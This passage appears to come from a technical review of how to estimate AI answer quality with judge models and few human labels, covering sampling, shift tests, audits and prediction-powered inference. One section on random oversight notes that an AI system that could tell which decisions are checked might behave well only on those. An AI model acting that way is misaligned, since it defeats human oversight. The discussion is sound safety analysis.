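If every answer had an equal chance of being labelled, the developer would need about 643 labels to match the best targeting. But a developer who uses 450 of the 500 labels on hard answers does worse than one who samples at random and has no judge model. Each everyday label then represents 1,600 answers, so a single error by the judge model among those 50 moves the estimate by 1.6 percentage points. The same problem arises when a judge model is confident about a group of answers that it often gets wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* adds a safeguard called a robustness wrapper. Even the crude safeguard in the last row of the table, which assigns half the labels at random, recovers most of the loss.

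*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends targeted labelling from averages over single items to averages over pairs or larger groups, such as the share of pairs of answers that a judge model ranks in the same order as people do. In the paper's experiments on real data, targeted labelling gave substantially more precise estimates for the same number of labels, and the confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should.

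Convenience samples consist of labels already at hand, such as user clicks, flagged answers or old batches. They cost little, but nobody knows each item's chance of being included, so the developer can't correct the estimate by dividing by that chance. Suppose users click a rating button on 2% of the answers they approve of and 8% of those they don't. The pool then yields 1,640 positive and 1,440 negative ratings, an approval rate of 53% when the true rate is 82%. The estimate is 29 points too low, even though it uses six times as many labels as the random sample. Even if an old batch was a perfect random sample of last year's pool, users may now ask different questions, and the developer may have changed the guideline.

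Convenience samples also mislead developers who choose which examples to label for training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning under Label Shift*, give the example of a bird classifier for New York that is trained on Google images. A snowy owl looks the same on Google and in New York but may be much more common in one than the other. An algorithm that picks the most informative Google images can therefore miss the birds that matter in New York. Weighting the images can correct the proportions, but large weights make the results noisy. Picking similar numbers of each species reduces the need for weights, but the developer has to rely on the model's predictions of species, and wrong predictions introduce bias.

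Zhao and colleagues first pick a roughly even mix of predicted classes and then weight it towards the target. They use this order because evening out a skewed set takes fewer extra images than skewing an even one. A set of 99 images of one class and 1 of another needs only 98 more to become even, but an even set of 100 needs 4,900 more to reach a ratio of 99 to 1. In their experiments on two standard image collections and a set of bird photographs, the approach made existing selection methods up to 60% more efficient.

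A developer can still use clicks and flags as strata. For example, the developer can label a random sample of the flagged answers in the pool and another of the rest. This directs more labels to likely failures and keeps each answer's chance of selection known.

The main argument for random labelling is that one sample serves every later question. Choosing labels to estimate the approval rate may leave few for a question about tone or medical advice. Random labelling also finds things that nobody was looking for. A type of answer that makes up 1% of the pool has a 99.3% chance of appearing at least once among 500 random answers, however the judge model scores it. Targeting is better when labels are expensive, the developer has one main question, and earlier labels show where the judge model goes wrong. Without such evidence, labelling a large share at random is worth the small loss of precision.

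### Random checks and average behaviour

Random labelling also has a role in overseeing AI systems, where people can check only a few of their decisions. Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* describes a setting in which people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Christiano's formal version uses the largest difference that one decision can make (ρ), the delay before the system can learn from a decision (k) and the number of decisions (T). The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, to at most the order of ρk√T, so that the loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows.

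Christiano argues that a developer can reach this goal by training on the decisions that actually arise, with an unbiased estimate of how good each one is. The system may do badly for a while when its inputs change, but retraining corrects this, and the harm is small because each decision matters little. His post doesn't discuss how many decisions people would have to evaluate. He addresses that in his writing on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where a system has to do well in every episode but gets feedback on only some of them.

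Together, the two ideas imply that random oversight is enough for average behaviour. If people judge each decision with probability q, the developer can divide each judgement by q and enter zero for the decisions nobody judged. This gives an unbiased estimate over all decisions, for the same reason that inverse-probability weighting does, but the estimate is noisier. If people judge one decision in 200, the standard bound on the total loss grows by a factor of √200, or about 14. That bound holds for convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, and Christiano gives only informal reasons for expecting similar behaviour there.

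The argument also requires that people's judgements are right on average and that the system cannot tell in advance which decisions they will check, since otherwise it could behave well only on those. Christiano warns that, even when every decision is low-stakes, a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. Checking more of those steps wouldn't help if the raters cannot see what is wrong with them.

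Random checks give much weaker assurance about rare failures. Suppose raters find no dangerous answer among the 500. The true failure rate r could still be as high as about 0.6%, the value that solves (1 − r)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05. If the pool contained 600 dangerous answers, a random sample of 500 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. To be 95% sure of catching at least one dangerous answer, people would have to label about 26,000 answers if the pool contained ten, and 95,000 if it contained only one.

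Whether this matters depends on how much harm one failure can do. Six hundred bad answers in 100,000 are tolerable if they are clumsy recipes, but not if they help someone hurt other people. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the same point about training, which usually maximises average performance and so can fail to control the probability of rare, very harmful events. Current methods for estimating that probability depend on finding inputs that make a model behave catastrophically, but there are too many possible inputs to search them all.

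Targeting helps to find such failures but is poor at ruling them out. Suppose a detector flags 2,000 suspicious answers, and the developer divides 500 labels equally between these and the rest. The raters will probably find more failures than in a random sample. But if they find none among the 250 unflagged answers they check, the failure rate among all unflagged answers could still be as high as 1.2%, or nearly 1,200 answers. That limit is twice what it would be if they had checked 500 unflagged answers and found no failures.

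### Comparing the inputs

A developer who inherits a labelled sample, or who suspects that raters skipped some items, can check whether the sample's inputs resemble the pool's. Simple counts of topics, languages and lengths are a sensible first check. In the running example, they would be enough to show the mismatch, because half of the labelled answers are hard, compared with a fifth of the pool.

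A classifier makes it easier to find differences that involve many features at once. The developer mixes the 500 labelled answers with 500 random ones from the pool and trains a classifier on half of the mixture to predict from an answer's features alone which set it came from. If the sets share a distribution, the classifier will be right about 50% of the time on the other half. With 500 test answers, its accuracy would exceed 53.7% by chance only about once in twenty times. In the running example, the best rule is to guess "sample" for hard answers and "pool" for everyday ones, which is right 65% of the time.

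The classifier can also show where the sets differ, and its probabilities give estimates of the importance weights. If the two sets are mixed in equal parts and c(x) is the probability that an answer with features x came from the sample, the weight is (1 − c(x))/c(x). A hard answer has c = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.714, which gives a weight of 0.4, the same as before.

A kernel two-sample test does the same job without training a classifier. A kernel k is a function that measures how similar two items are. The test compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between them:

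D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from the sample, and z and z′ from the pool. For a crude kernel that equals 1 if two answers are of the same type and 0 otherwise, the running example gives D = 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. To judge whether a value is too large for chance, the developer shuffles the items between the two sets many times and recomputes D after each shuffle.

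The crude kernel detects only a change in the shares of the two types. With some other kernels, including the common Gaussian kernel, D is zero only if the two distributions are identical, though the choice of kernel still affects which differences a small sample can detect. For text, the developer usually applies the kernel to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to summarise a passage. The test cannot detect a difference that the embeddings leave out.

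Miao and Lu (2024), in *Task-Agnostic Machine-Learning-Assisted Inference*, propose a simpler check for studies that combine a few labels with many predictions. The analyst computes the quantity of interest from the predictions alone, separately for the labelled and unlabelled sets, and divides the difference by its standard error. Suppose the judge model passes 88% of everyday answers and 40% of hard ones, so it passes 64% of the even-split sample and 78.4% of the pool. The standard error of the difference is about 0.0215, which makes the gap 6.7 standard errors. Miao and Lu recommend treating a p-value below 0.1 as evidence that the sets differ and, in that case, interpreting the results with caution.

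This check directly measures something that could distort the estimate, but it compares only the average prediction. A sample with too many hard answers and too many very easy ones can have the same average as the pool. At the 0.1 threshold, a properly drawn random sample will trigger the warning one time in ten. Ten independent checks of this kind would produce at least one false warning 65% of the time.

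None of these tests can prove a match. With 500 labelled answers drawn in roughly the pool's proportions, the pass rates have to differ by about 4.6 percentage points before Miao and Lu's check gives a warning 80% of the time. With 50,000 old ratings, a gap of less than half a point would trigger the warning as often, even if it made no practical difference. The developer should therefore consider how large a difference is and whether it is likely to affect judgements. For example, having too many answers from Tuesdays is probably harmless.

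### Why matching inputs are not enough

Suppose the developer draws a random sample of 500 answers, but the raters use the old guideline from the earlier example. The classifier does no better than guessing, D is close to zero, and the judge model's pass rates agree, but the estimate is still 82% when the true rate is 74%.

This would happen with any check on inputs, because such a check uses only the features x in the two sets. If p(x) = q(x), the result has the same distribution whether the rules p(y|x) and q(y|x) are equal or completely different. The check will therefore give a warning under concept shift exactly as often as it gives a false warning when nothing has changed. This also applies to Miao and Lu's check, because a prediction is a function of the features.

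A mismatch in the inputs also doesn't reveal the type of shift, for the reason Tasche gave. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't assume a type of shift but needs some information about labels in the new distribution. For example, it can use two batches of unlabelled items if the developer knows that 70% of one batch and 30% of the other belong to the positive class. Fresh human labels are the most direct source of this information, and the less direct the information is, the more the method depends on such proportions being right.

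### Auditing with fresh labels

For an audit, the developer draws a new random sample of answers from the pool and has people judge them under the current guideline. Each answer's residual is the human label minus the judge model's prediction, e = y − f(x). The average residual estimates the error in the average prediction, E_P[Y] − E_P[f(X)]. If the average residual is clearly different from zero, the predictions are wrong on average for this pool, whatever kind of shift is responsible. The audit must exclude answers used to train or calibrate the judge model.

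The number of labels depends on the standard deviation s of the residuals and the smallest error δ that the developer wants to detect. For a test at the 5% level that finds an error of that size 80% of the time, the formula is

m = ((1.96 + 0.84) · s/δ)².

With s = 0.35 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 384 labels. An error of 0.10 would require 96, and an error of 0.02 would require 2,401. For the new guideline, where the predictions are 8 points too high, 150 labels would be enough.

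A non-significant result doesn't show that the predictions are right. If 200 labels give an average residual of −0.02, the developer should report the 95% interval, which runs from about −0.07 to 0.03. Errors can also cancel across groups. If the predictions are 5 points too low for everyday answers, which make up 80% of the pool, and 20 points too high for hard ones, which make up the other 20%, the average residual is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0. Checking each group separately would reveal this, but each group would need enough labels.

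An audit of 384 random answers is large when the original sample had only 500. A developer could use those 384 labels to estimate the approval rate without any predictions, with a standard error of about 0.02. The audit makes more sense when the developer wants to reuse the same judge model, for example every month or for a series of new models, and needs to know when the judge has stopped working.

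### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, build this audit into a procedure for comparing AI models. They call each model, together with its instructions and settings, a policy, meaning a distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The developer collects trusted labels for some of one policy's answers and fits a curve that converts a cheap judge model's scores into expected labels. The curve can also account for answer length, because judge models often favour long answers. The developer then applies the curve to other policies' answers.

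The curve can fail even when every policy gets the same prompts. A new policy may write in a style that the judge model overrates, so that a score of 0.8 no longer corresponds to the same quality. Landesberg and Narayan therefore test whether the mean residual is zero for each new policy. If it isn't, the developer should refit the curve with labels for that policy or refuse to report its absolute score. They suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy. With a residual spread of 0.35, 50 labels are enough to detect an error of about 14 percentage points, and 200 labels an error of about 7, so a policy that passes the test could still be off by several points.

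The test used 4,961 English prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users talk to anonymous models. The curve came from answers by a base policy, Llama 3.3 70B with ordinary instructions. A clone differed from the base policy only in its random seed. The other three policies were the same model with modified instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and an adversarial policy that gave deliberately confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-5 scored every answer in place of human raters, and GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much, was the judge model.

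| Policy | Mean residual | Effective sample size, raw weights | After smoothing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the base | No significant difference from zero | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Modified instructions | No significant difference from zero | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | No significant difference from zero | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Adversarial | −0.31 | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

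The audit flagged only the adversarial policy, whose answers the calibrated scores overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a residual spread of 0.35, about ten labels would be enough to detect an error that large at the 5% level, so the result is little evidence of how the audit handles subtle failures. Landesberg and Narayan add that the policy still ranks last, because its corrected score of about 0.48 is well below the others' 0.75 or so. But adding back the 0.31 gives an uncorrected score of 0.79, which would have put it first. Either at least one of these figures is wrong, or the ranking was not as safe as they say.

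They ran 13 estimation methods with different numbers of prompts and labels, repeating each combination 50 times. The method that scored fresh answers with the length-adjusted curve ordered 94.4% of policy pairs correctly, compared with 90.9% for raw judge scores. With nearly all the prompts and GPT-5 labels on 5% of them, it reached 99%, at about a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 score everything. The raw scores did much worse as absolute values, and their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. Intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the curve contained it about 95% of the time.

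Another of their experiments shows why the choice of labelled items matters even with a good judge model. They used 9,999 pairs of Arena answers, in which answer A won about half the time, and changed the share of A wins in the labelled set but not in the test set. The calibrated estimate was 14 points too low when A won 30% of the labelled pairs, and 14 points too high when A won 70%. An estimate based on the judge model's error rates within each label, like the label-shift correction described earlier, had an average bias of less than 0.7 points. When the proportions matched, however, the calibrated estimate's typical error was less than a third of that of the error-rate estimate. The calibrated estimate is therefore the better choice for a developer who can draw a random sample, while the error-rate estimate may be better for one who has only a sample of unknown proportions.

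### Why weighting failed in the benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate the new policies without generating new answers. They weighted each of the base policy's answers by how much more probable it was under the new policy than under the base. For the three policies other than the clone, a few answers got almost all the weight, and the effective sample size was less than 1% of the actual one. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80% of the actual one, but the smoothed estimates still ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, slightly worse than chance.

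The effective sample size can be high despite such a failure because its formula uses only the weights of the answers in the sample. Suppose half the pool were in Welsh and all 500 labelled answers were in English. The English answers could all have equal weights, giving an effective sample size of 500, although nobody had judged any of the Welsh ones. Landesberg and Narayan measure what is missing with target-typicality coverage. They set a cut-off at the level of surprise, under a new policy, that 90% of that policy's own answers fall within. Coverage is the share of the base policy's answers that also fall within it. It was 19% to 49% for the three policies, and they advise against weighting when it is below 70%.

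Low coverage is their main explanation, but it seems incomplete given their numbers. In their lower bound for the standard error, coverage enters as 0.9/√coverage, which is 2.1 for the larger model and 1.3 for the modified instructions. Yet they report that the standard errors grew by factors of at least 24 and 61. If those factors follow the bound, most of the increase comes from its other term, which measures how differently the two policies distribute their answers within the typical region. That would also explain why the policy with the best coverage of the three had the largest increase.

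The probabilities behind the weights were also unreliable. The clone is the same model as the base, so its weights should all have been close to one and its effective sample size close to 100%, but its effective sample size was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan say they cannot separate the effect of bad probabilities from that of low coverage. Either way, they advise having the new policy answer the prompts and applying the calibrated judge model to those answers, which is usually feasible because generating text costs much less than judging it. Adding the weighted old answers to this estimate did not improve it, since 94.1% of pairs were in the right order with them and 94.4% without them.

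### GPT-5 in place of people

The benchmark's largest limitation is that its trusted labels came from GPT-5. Landesberg and Narayan say that these labels would normally come from human raters or business outcomes, and that their work does not cover how to choose the source. The audit's statistical reasoning is the same for any source of labels, but its success rates may differ. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano come from the same company and may share preferences. If both overrate confident answers by the same amount, the residuals are zero and the audit passes, even though people would disagree with both models.

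Human labels are probably also noisier than GPT-5's. GPT-5 scored each answer once, with some randomness, but human raters differ from one another in taste, expertise and attention. If this raised the residual spread from 0.35 to 0.5, detecting an error of 0.05 would take 784 labels instead of 384.

Landesberg and Narayan also checked scores against automated tests of code, which don't depend on another model's opinion. GPT-4o mini judged its own solutions to a set of programming problems, and the tests established whether those solutions were correct. The mean residual was −0.065, so the calibrated scores were 6.5 points too high on average, and the audit detected this error (p = 0.006). Its size is closer to what a developer would worry about in practice, but passing a test is a much clearer standard than whether people approve of an answer. For the Arena prompts, a developer could have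 people judge a few hundred random answers and run the same residual test on GPT-5's scores.

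## Estimating the average human judgement over the pool

A developer can use the residuals from an audit to correct a judge model's bias as well as detect it. If the model's predictions are two percentage points too high on average, the developer can subtract two points from their mean. The corrected figure combines the 500 trustworthy labels with the 100,000 biased predictions.

### Correcting the judge model's average

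Prediction-powered inference (PPI), the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, makes this correction and puts a confidence interval around the result. For an average, it takes the mean prediction over the pool and adds the mean residual in the human-labelled sample:

PPI estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)),

where the first sum runs over the N pool items and the second over the n labelled ones. Its expected value is E_P[f(X)] + E_Q[Y] − E_Q[f(X)]. When P = Q, the two terms in f cancel and leave E_P[Y], so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge model is. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. The formula for targeted labelling in the previous section reduces to it when every answer has the same chance of a label.

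The two averages come from separate items, so their variances add:

variance = Var(Y − f(X))/n + Var(f(X))/N.

With a pool of 100,000, the second term is tiny, so the precision depends on how much the residuals vary and on the number of labels.

Suppose the judge model passes 95% of the everyday answers that people approve (its sensitivity) and fails 80% of those they reject (its specificity). For hard answers, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 50%.

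| | Everyday | Hard | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approve | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Judge model passes | 0.875 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Mean residual | 0.025 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Judge model is wrong | 6.5% | 35% | 12.2% |

When labels and predictions are all 0 or 1, a squared residual is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so the variance of the residuals is the error rate minus the square of the mean residual, or 0.122 − 0.0001 = 0.1219. With 500 random labels, the standard error is √(0.1219/500 + 0.1411/100,000), or 0.0157, compared with 0.0172 from the labels alone.

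### Why a mediocre judge model saves so little

The judge model is wrong about 12.2% of answers, yet adding its 100,000 verdicts improves precision only as much as about 100 extra labels would. The gain is small because most answers in this pool are approved, so approving every answer would be wrong just 18% of the time.

PPI replaces the variance of the labels, 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148, with that of the residuals, 0.122. At this approval rate, a judge model whose errors balance out must be wrong on less than 14.8% of answers to help at all, and on less than about 3.7% to halve the standard error. If people approved only half of the answers, the 14.8% limit would rise to 25%.

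The raw pass rate looks like a better estimate than it is because the judge model's errors mostly cancel in the average. The model wrongly passes 6,600 answers and wrongly fails 5,600, so its pass rate of 0.83 is close to the true 0.82. But all 12,200 errors add to the variance, and the developer couldn't know that they cancel without labels.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the general condition. When labelled items are a small fraction of the data, PPI is more precise than the labels alone if

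Var(f(X)) < 2 Cov(Y, f(X)).

In the running example, 0.141 is less than 0.167, so PPI helps a little. For hard answers alone, 0.228 is greater than 0.150, so using PPI to estimate their approval rate would be less precise than ignoring the judge model.

Much of plain PPI's disappointing result comes from giving full weight to a mediocre judge model's verdicts. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this loss by multiplying every prediction by a number λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and λ = 0 gives the average of the labels. For a mean, the best value is about Cov(Y, f(X))/Var(f(X)), which is 0.59 here. This reduces the standard error to 0.0140, as if the developer had about 750 labels. Some of the later methods that Song and colleagues review let λ differ between groups. With 400 everyday and 100 hard labels, the best values are 0.62 for the everyday group and 0.33 for the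 hard group, and the standard error is 0.0130, equivalent to about 880 labels.

In large samples, PPI++ is never less precise than an estimate from the labels alone. That guarantee is weaker with few labels, because the developer has to estimate λ from them.

Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, show that the ideal prediction for estimating a mean is E[Y|x], the true probability that people approve an answer with features x, but they consider it unrealistic to expect this of an actual model. Other estimators can reach the best possible precision in theory, but they need a good estimate of that probability, which is hard to get from few labels. Zou and colleagues defend PPI as a simple alternative that accepts any prediction model, and point out that the theoretically better estimators don't always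 perform better in finite samples.

The savings in real applications vary widely. Angelopoulos and colleagues counted how many labels they needed to reach a statistically significant conclusion with and without predictions. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labels with PPI and 449 without. To detect deforestation in the Amazon, they needed 21 with PPI and 35 without. For the link between income and private health insurance, PPI saved only 16%, reducing the number of labels from 6,653 to 5,569. In the running example it saves 17%, because about 415 labels with PPI give the same precision as 500 without. The uncorrected predictions gave narrow intervals that missed the true value in all of these applications.

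The judge model must not be trained on the labels used to correct it. When Song and colleagues did this with housing-price data, the intervals were too narrow. A developer with no other labels can use cross-prediction, which divides the labels into, for example, five parts. It trains a judge model on four parts and computes residuals on the fifth, then repeats this until it has computed residuals on every part.

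### Adjusting for the judge model's error rates

PPI needs the mean residual to be the same in the human-labelled sample and the pool. A change in the share of good answers is enough to break this condition, even if the judge model treats good and bad answers exactly as before.

Suppose a different judge model has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and people would approve half of the answers in the pool. The labelled answers come from a batch with 75% approval, but its approved and rejected answers are each typical of those in the pool, so this is label shift. The judge model passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 of the pool. In the labelled batch it passes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, the same share that people approved. The mean residual is therefore zero, and PPI leaves the raw figure of 0.60 unchanged. With 500 labels, PPI's 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.63 and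 misses the true value of 0.50.

For an approval rate a, the mean residual is a(1 − sensitivity) − (1 − a)(1 − specificity). If the judge model wrongly fails 10% of the answers humans approve and wrongly passes 30% of those they reject, the two kinds of error cancel at an approval rate of 75%, but not at 50%. In general, the bias of PPI under label shift is the difference between the approval rates in the labelled and unlabelled data, multiplied by the sum of the judge model's two error rates. For approval rates of 75% and 50%, this is 0.25 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.10.

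Another approach, conditional calibration, uses the rates at which people approve the answers that the judge model passes and the ones that it fails. In the labelled batch, these rates are 90% and 30%. The judge passes 60% of the pool, so the estimate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, which is even further from the truth. The estimate is too high because bad answers are more common in the pool, which makes a pass weaker evidence of a good answer. People would approve only 75% of the answers that the judge passes there.

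The Rogan–Gladen adjustment uses the error rates themselves, which label shift doesn't change. Two epidemiologists published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. As in the first section, the pass rate in the pool is a × sensitivity + (1 − a)(1 − specificity), and solving for a gives

a = (pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50.

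Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same idea in the label-shift version of PPI, which they applied to the plankton images, so only ordinary PPI fails here.

The adjustment is expensive in precision. If people approved m₁ of the labelled answers and rejected m₀, its variance is approximately

[pass rate × (1 − pass rate)/N + (1 − a)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + a² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

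With 375 approved and 125 rejected answers, the standard error is 0.037, about twice that of PPI. Much of the difference comes from dividing by a small number, which magnifies every error in the estimated rates. The denominator shrinks towards zero as the judge model's verdicts become unrelated to people's.

The adjustment also performs poorly when there is no shift to correct. For the 500 random labels in the running example, its standard error is 0.024, so the developer would do better to average the labels and ignore the judge model. The adjustment uses the labels only to estimate the judge model's error rates. It discards the sample's approval rate, which is a good estimate of the pool's approval rate when the sample is random.

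### Tests with language models as judges

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend the Rogan–Gladen adjustment for language models that judge other models' answers. They derive the variance above by treating the pass rate, sensitivity and specificity as independent estimates and calculating how much a small error in each would change the result. Because intervals based on small counts tend to be too narrow, they also add one imaginary correct judgement and one imaginary incorrect judgement to each group.

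Their simulations used 1,000 test answers, 200 labelled answers, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They varied the true approval rate from 0% to 100% and ran 10,000 repetitions at each value. The raw pass rate was too high when true approval was below 75% and too low when it was above. Its 95% intervals almost never contained the true value except near 75%, while the adjusted intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

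To simulate label shift, Lee and colleagues fixed the true rate in the test set at 0.5 and varied the rate in the labelled set from 0.25 to 0.75. The example above is one end of that range. Only the adjusted estimate stayed unbiased across that range. They call this robustness to distribution shift, but the simulation kept the judge's error rates fixed, as they are under label shift. They acknowledge that answer length, style or the type of prompt could change those error rates between data sets.

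They also propose reducing the variance by choosing the ratio of rejected to approved answers in the labelled set. This ratio should be about (1/pass rate − 1) × √κ, where κ is the share of rejected answers that the judge wrongly passes divided by the share of approved answers that it wrongly fails. In the label-shift example, this means 268 rejected and 232 approved answers, and the standard error falls from 0.037 to 0.029. A developer with a large stock of old labels can select answers in this ratio, but with new answers, nobody knows which ones people will reject until they have judged them. Looking for rejected answers among those that the judge failed would not solve this, because it would make the judge's specificity look higher than it is.

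The method extends to more than two grades, but each additional grade adds more error rates to estimate. In a simulation with six peer-review scores and 1,000 items, the raw judge put 312 items in the "weak accept" class, which actually had 250. The adjustment reduced the count to 265, but the adjusted counts varied about five times as much from run to run.

Lee and colleagues tested the adjustment on people's votes from Chatbot Arena, estimating the win rates of six older models, including GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates and tested on the other 90%. The adjustment reduced the average bias for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate Alpaca-13B, which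 won 36% of its comparisons, from FastChat-T5, which won 30%.

The effect on rankings depended on the judge. This table shows how often the estimates put all six models in the right order.

| Judge | Votes used to estimate error rates | Raw scores | Adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

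If a judge had the same error rates for every model it scored, its raw scores would be biased but would still rank the models correctly, apart from sampling error. The poor raw rankings from Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore suggest that these judges' error rates differed between models. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already good, and with few labels the adjustment mostly added noise to it.

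Lee and colleagues then asked whether a developer with a fixed number of human labels should use them to adjust a judge's scores or simply average them. In theory, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 85.4% before the adjusted estimate can have the lower variance. When both are 90%, the adjusted estimate has the lower variance for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they compared on Arena pairs involving Alpaca-13B was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of model answers, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for the adjustment to help in estimating GPT-4's win rate.

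This comparison applies to the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, and it doesn't show that the seven judges were useless. If the labelled pairs are a random sample of the pool, PPI++ can use even a weak judge without losing precision in large samples. In the running example, the same judge model and the same 500 labels give a standard error of 0.024 with the Rogan–Gladen adjustment and 0.014 with PPI++. The adjustment is worth the larger standard error when the share of good answers in the labelled set differs from that in the pool and the developer has reason to trust the error rates.

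### When the mix of questions differs

The Rogan–Gladen adjustment has its own weakness when the developer labels 250 everyday and 250 hard answers. The judge model from the start of this section passes 76.25% of that sample, and people approve 70%, so the mean residual is −0.0625. PPI adds this to the pool's pass rate of 0.83 and gets 0.77, because hard answers, which the judge model overrates, have too much influence on the correction.

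The adjusted estimate is wrong in the other direction. The judge model's sensitivity is 0.90 in the sample but 0.93 in the pool, and its specificity is 0.55 in the sample but 0.63 in the pool. With the sample's rates, the formula gives (0.83 + 0.55 − 1)/(0.896 + 0.55 − 1) = 0.85. The developer can't detect the error from this result, because 0.85 is a plausible approval rate. The result would fall outside 0 to 1 only if the judge model passed less than 45% or more than 90% of the pool.

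Weighted PPI corrects for the mix by applying importance weights to the residuals:

(1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)).

Everyday answers have a weight of 1.6 and a mean residual of 0.025, while hard answers have a weight of 0.4 and a mean residual of −0.15. The weighted mean residual is (1.6 × 0.025 − 0.4 × 0.15)/2 = −0.01, so the estimate is 0.83 − 0.01 = 0.82. Its standard error is 0.0148, compared with 0.0164 for the weighted labels alone.

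The methods differ in what they need to stay the same between the labelled sample and the pool:

| Estimator | What must stay the same | Label shift (true value 0.50) | Covariate shift (true value 0.82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the labels | Approval rate | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Raw judge model | Nothing, but its errors must cancel in the pool | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| PPI | Mean residual | 0.60 | 0.77 |
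| Conditional calibration | Approval rate among passed answers and among failed ones | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Rogan–Gladen adjustment | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Weighted PPI | Mean residual for each kind of answer | 0.66 | 0.82 |

In the label-shift column, the only recorded feature is the judge model's verdict, so weighted PPI gives the same result as conditional calibration.

The choice should depend on how the labelled sample was selected. PPI++ suits a random sample, and weighted PPI suits one that the developer selected by topic or another recorded feature. If people's opinion of an answer affected its chance of selection, as with a complaint button, the Rogan–Gladen adjustment is more appropriate. It is also useful to compare the estimates. When PPI gives 0.77 and the adjustment gives 0.85, at least one of their assumptions is false or the sampling error is large.

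When the judge's error rates depend on something like answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest applying the adjustment to each group separately and then averaging the results, weighted by each group's share of the pool. With question types as the groups, this gives approval rates of 0.90 and 0.50, and so the correct overall rate of 0.82. It would also work if the share of good answers within each type had changed. But the denominator for hard answers is only 0.80 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.30, and the overall standard error rises to about 0.025.

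### When the weights are uncertain

A developer who selected the labelled answers knows each answer's chance of being labelled, π(x). Zou and colleagues distinguish three populations the developer might want to describe: all the data, the unlabelled items and the labelled ones. In one of their examples, a social media company labels comments only from selected accounts, such as those with many followers. For an estimate of problematic comments on the whole platform, the weight is proportional to 1/π(x). For an estimate among the unlabelled comments, it is proportional to (1 − π(x))/π(x). In the running example, everyday answers would have a weight of 320 or 319 and hard ones 80 or 79, so the choice makes almost no difference, though it would matter if people had labelled half the data.

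For an inherited sample, the developer has to estimate π(x), for instance with the classifier from the previous section. Zou and colleagues extend their method to this case, but their guarantee requires a good model of how items came to be labelled.

Doubly robust estimators offer some protection against wrong weights. They have the same form as weighted PPI, but use a model m(x) that tries to estimate the true approval probability μ(x) for each kind of answer. If ŵ(x) is the estimated weight, the bias in large samples is

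E_Q[(ŵ(X) − w(X)) × (μ(X) − m(X))].

This is zero if either the weights or the approval model is right, and small if both are nearly right, because the two errors multiply.

Suppose the developer uses weights of 1.4 and 0.6 instead of 1.6 and 0.4, as if 30% of the pool were hard. The weighted average of the labels is then 0.78, 4 points too low. With the judge model's predictions as m(x), the errors μ(x) − m(x) are 0.025 and −0.15, and the estimate is 0.80. With the correct approval rates of 0.90 and 0.50 as m(x), the estimate is 0.82 whatever the weights. This works only if the judge model's average prediction is right for each kind of answer, though its predictions for individual answers can be wrong.
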